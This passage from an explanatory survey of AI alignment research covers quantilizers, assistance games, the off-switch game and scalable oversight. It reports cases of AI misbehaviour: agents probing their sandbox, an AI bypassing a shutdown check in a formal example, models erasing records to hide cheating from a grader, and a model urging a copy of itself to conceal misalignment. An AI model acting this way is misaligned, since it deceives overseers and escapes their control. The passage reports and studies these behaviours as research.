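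Research on mild optimization has made less visible progress. Carey's mixed results with quantilizers in 2019 gave no strong reason to use them. But the problem has become easier to observe. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that agents became more likely to probe their environment the longer it let them work, and that they rarely gave up even on tasks no model had solved. This behavior resembles MIRI's example of a robot that takes extreme measures to make its sandwich slightly more certain.

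Little public evidence suggests that developers use impact penalties or quantilizers. Overman and Bayati tested their method on commercial models, but this does not mean the companies that made those models use it. The main parts of OpenAI's plan after the incident were security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, and did not include an impact penalty. Developers who train language models on human feedback often penalize a model for moving far from its original behavior. This resembles a quantilizer, but it limits the average change, whereas a quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become. The resemblance is not evidence that developers took the idea from Taylor.

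### Assistance games

CHAI's early experiments used small grids and simple goals, and for years it was unclear whether assistance games could work in anything more complicated. Laidlaw, Russell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley tested them in a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan, and an AI assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier studies.

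A standard reinforcement learning method failed because the assistant's first attempts to place blocks were usually wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks made it slightly more active, but Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might try to prevent the human from building.

AssistanceZero, their new method, separates prediction from action. A neural network estimates what the person is trying to build and what they will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to search through possible plans, much as a chess program considers moves and replies. With the same simulated human, the standard method's assistant built none of the house on average, while AssistanceZero's built 27% and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

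The assistant also needed a realistic model of people. Simulated humans that aimed only to finish as efficiently as possible poorly predicted what real players did. A better model combined planning with imitation, using data from five people. This supports the old objection that a robot should not assume its user is fully rational.

Real players then built the same house alone, with an expert human assistant, and with each of two AI assistants. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitation and 4.0 for the human expert. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone.

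This work directly continues CHAI's 2016 research, and most of the new progress is experimental. It does not show that assistance games would improve on the usual training of language models, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with a full version of that training. They left language models to future work and suggested that another model could judge whether the assistant had done what the user wanted. Using such a judge would raise the problem of oversight again, because the judge might make mistakes that the assistant learns to exploit.

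The Minecraft assistant did not have an off switch. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied shutdown mathematically, for cases where the human and the AI each know something the other does not. Their example is a person who wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the deletion program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has the following value:

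| | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the person should refuse when she has version 1.0, where the average value is −1, and agree when she has version 2.0, where it is 2. The average result is 1. If the AI instead runs the older program without asking and asks only about the newer one, the average rises to 1.75. The AI therefore bypasses the off switch even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

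Garber and colleagues proved that the AI can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, as the original off-switch game assumed. Between this case and the opposite one, giving the human more information or letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can make the AI defer less. Their proofs still assume a single decision, a rational human and no penalty for asking.

Garber and colleagues, who worked at CHAI, cited a 2015 paper by Soares and others for the idea of corrigibility, and listed Carey's criticism among the work that had questioned the original game's assumptions. These citations are clear evidence that MIRI's research influenced CHAI's, but the evidence is limited to corrigibility and the dispute over it. Garber and colleagues did not cite the machine learning agenda in their review of earlier work.

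### Whether the results apply to more capable systems

Someone who agrees with MIRI can reply that all of this concerns systems people can still more or less control, and that the methods may fail when it matters most. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, similarly expects modern machine learning methods to cause severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough. ARC's researchers reject an algorithm if they can think of any plausible way for it to fail eventually, which lets them rule out most ideas without experiments. They admit that they may therefore miss methods that work because of some structure in real systems.

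Engels and colleagues calculated falling success rates, which support the reply. *The Oversight Game* cites 2024 research in which weak models could sometimes judge stronger ones but failed when the gap in ability was too large.

METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior and shared it with METR, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But METR said it may become more concerned if future models show far fewer faults, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

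Experiments now address some problems that researchers could not test in 2016, such as how systems conceal their faults. By 2026, OpenAI had found models that tried to erase or alter their records so that an automated grader would not notice cheating. METR reported that a model had tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Researchers can now study concealment through the cycle of testing and correction that Amodei recommended. So far they have studied clumsy cases, in which models stated their intentions openly in their written reasoning. These cases may be a poor guide to a system that hides its intentions well.

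### Were MIRI's problems intractable?

Most of the problems remain open as MIRI stated them. None of the later methods gives a learning system a goal it has no reason to fake, or guarantees that the system will make no significant mistakes. Taylor's view that the problems were very difficult has held up well.

Weaker versions of several problems were more tractable than MIRI's experience suggested. Christiano and colleagues made substantial progress on oversight within the period that MIRI had set aside for its agenda. They had no mathematical standard for a good backflip, but it was enough that people could recognize one. They also knew how to train large neural networks, and they paid contractors to compare video clips. MIRI's team was looking mainly for definitions and proofs. How tractable the problems looked in 2017 therefore depended partly on who was working on them and what they would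 accept as a solution.

Elasky and colleagues used language models as critics and judges, and Overman and Bayati used them as overseers. Nobody could have run these experiments in 2017, so it would be unfair to blame MIRI for missing everything that came later. MIRI may have been right to find the problems intractable at the time, even if better tools later made some of them easier.

Theory has also helped with these problems. Debate began with a theoretical argument, and Garber and colleagues found a flaw in a hopeful result about off switches without building anything. But theorists have made the most progress on simple games between a human and a machine, where each side's information and goals are clearly specified. They have made much less progress on how to state a goal about the real world in mathematical form, the problem that stopped Taylor.

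ARC continues to look for theoretical solutions and is trying to formalize explanations of how neural networks behave, so that researchers can recognize when an unfamiliar input may cause a failure. It expects to keep working on theory until it grows enough to branch out or becomes more pessimistic about whether the work is tractable.
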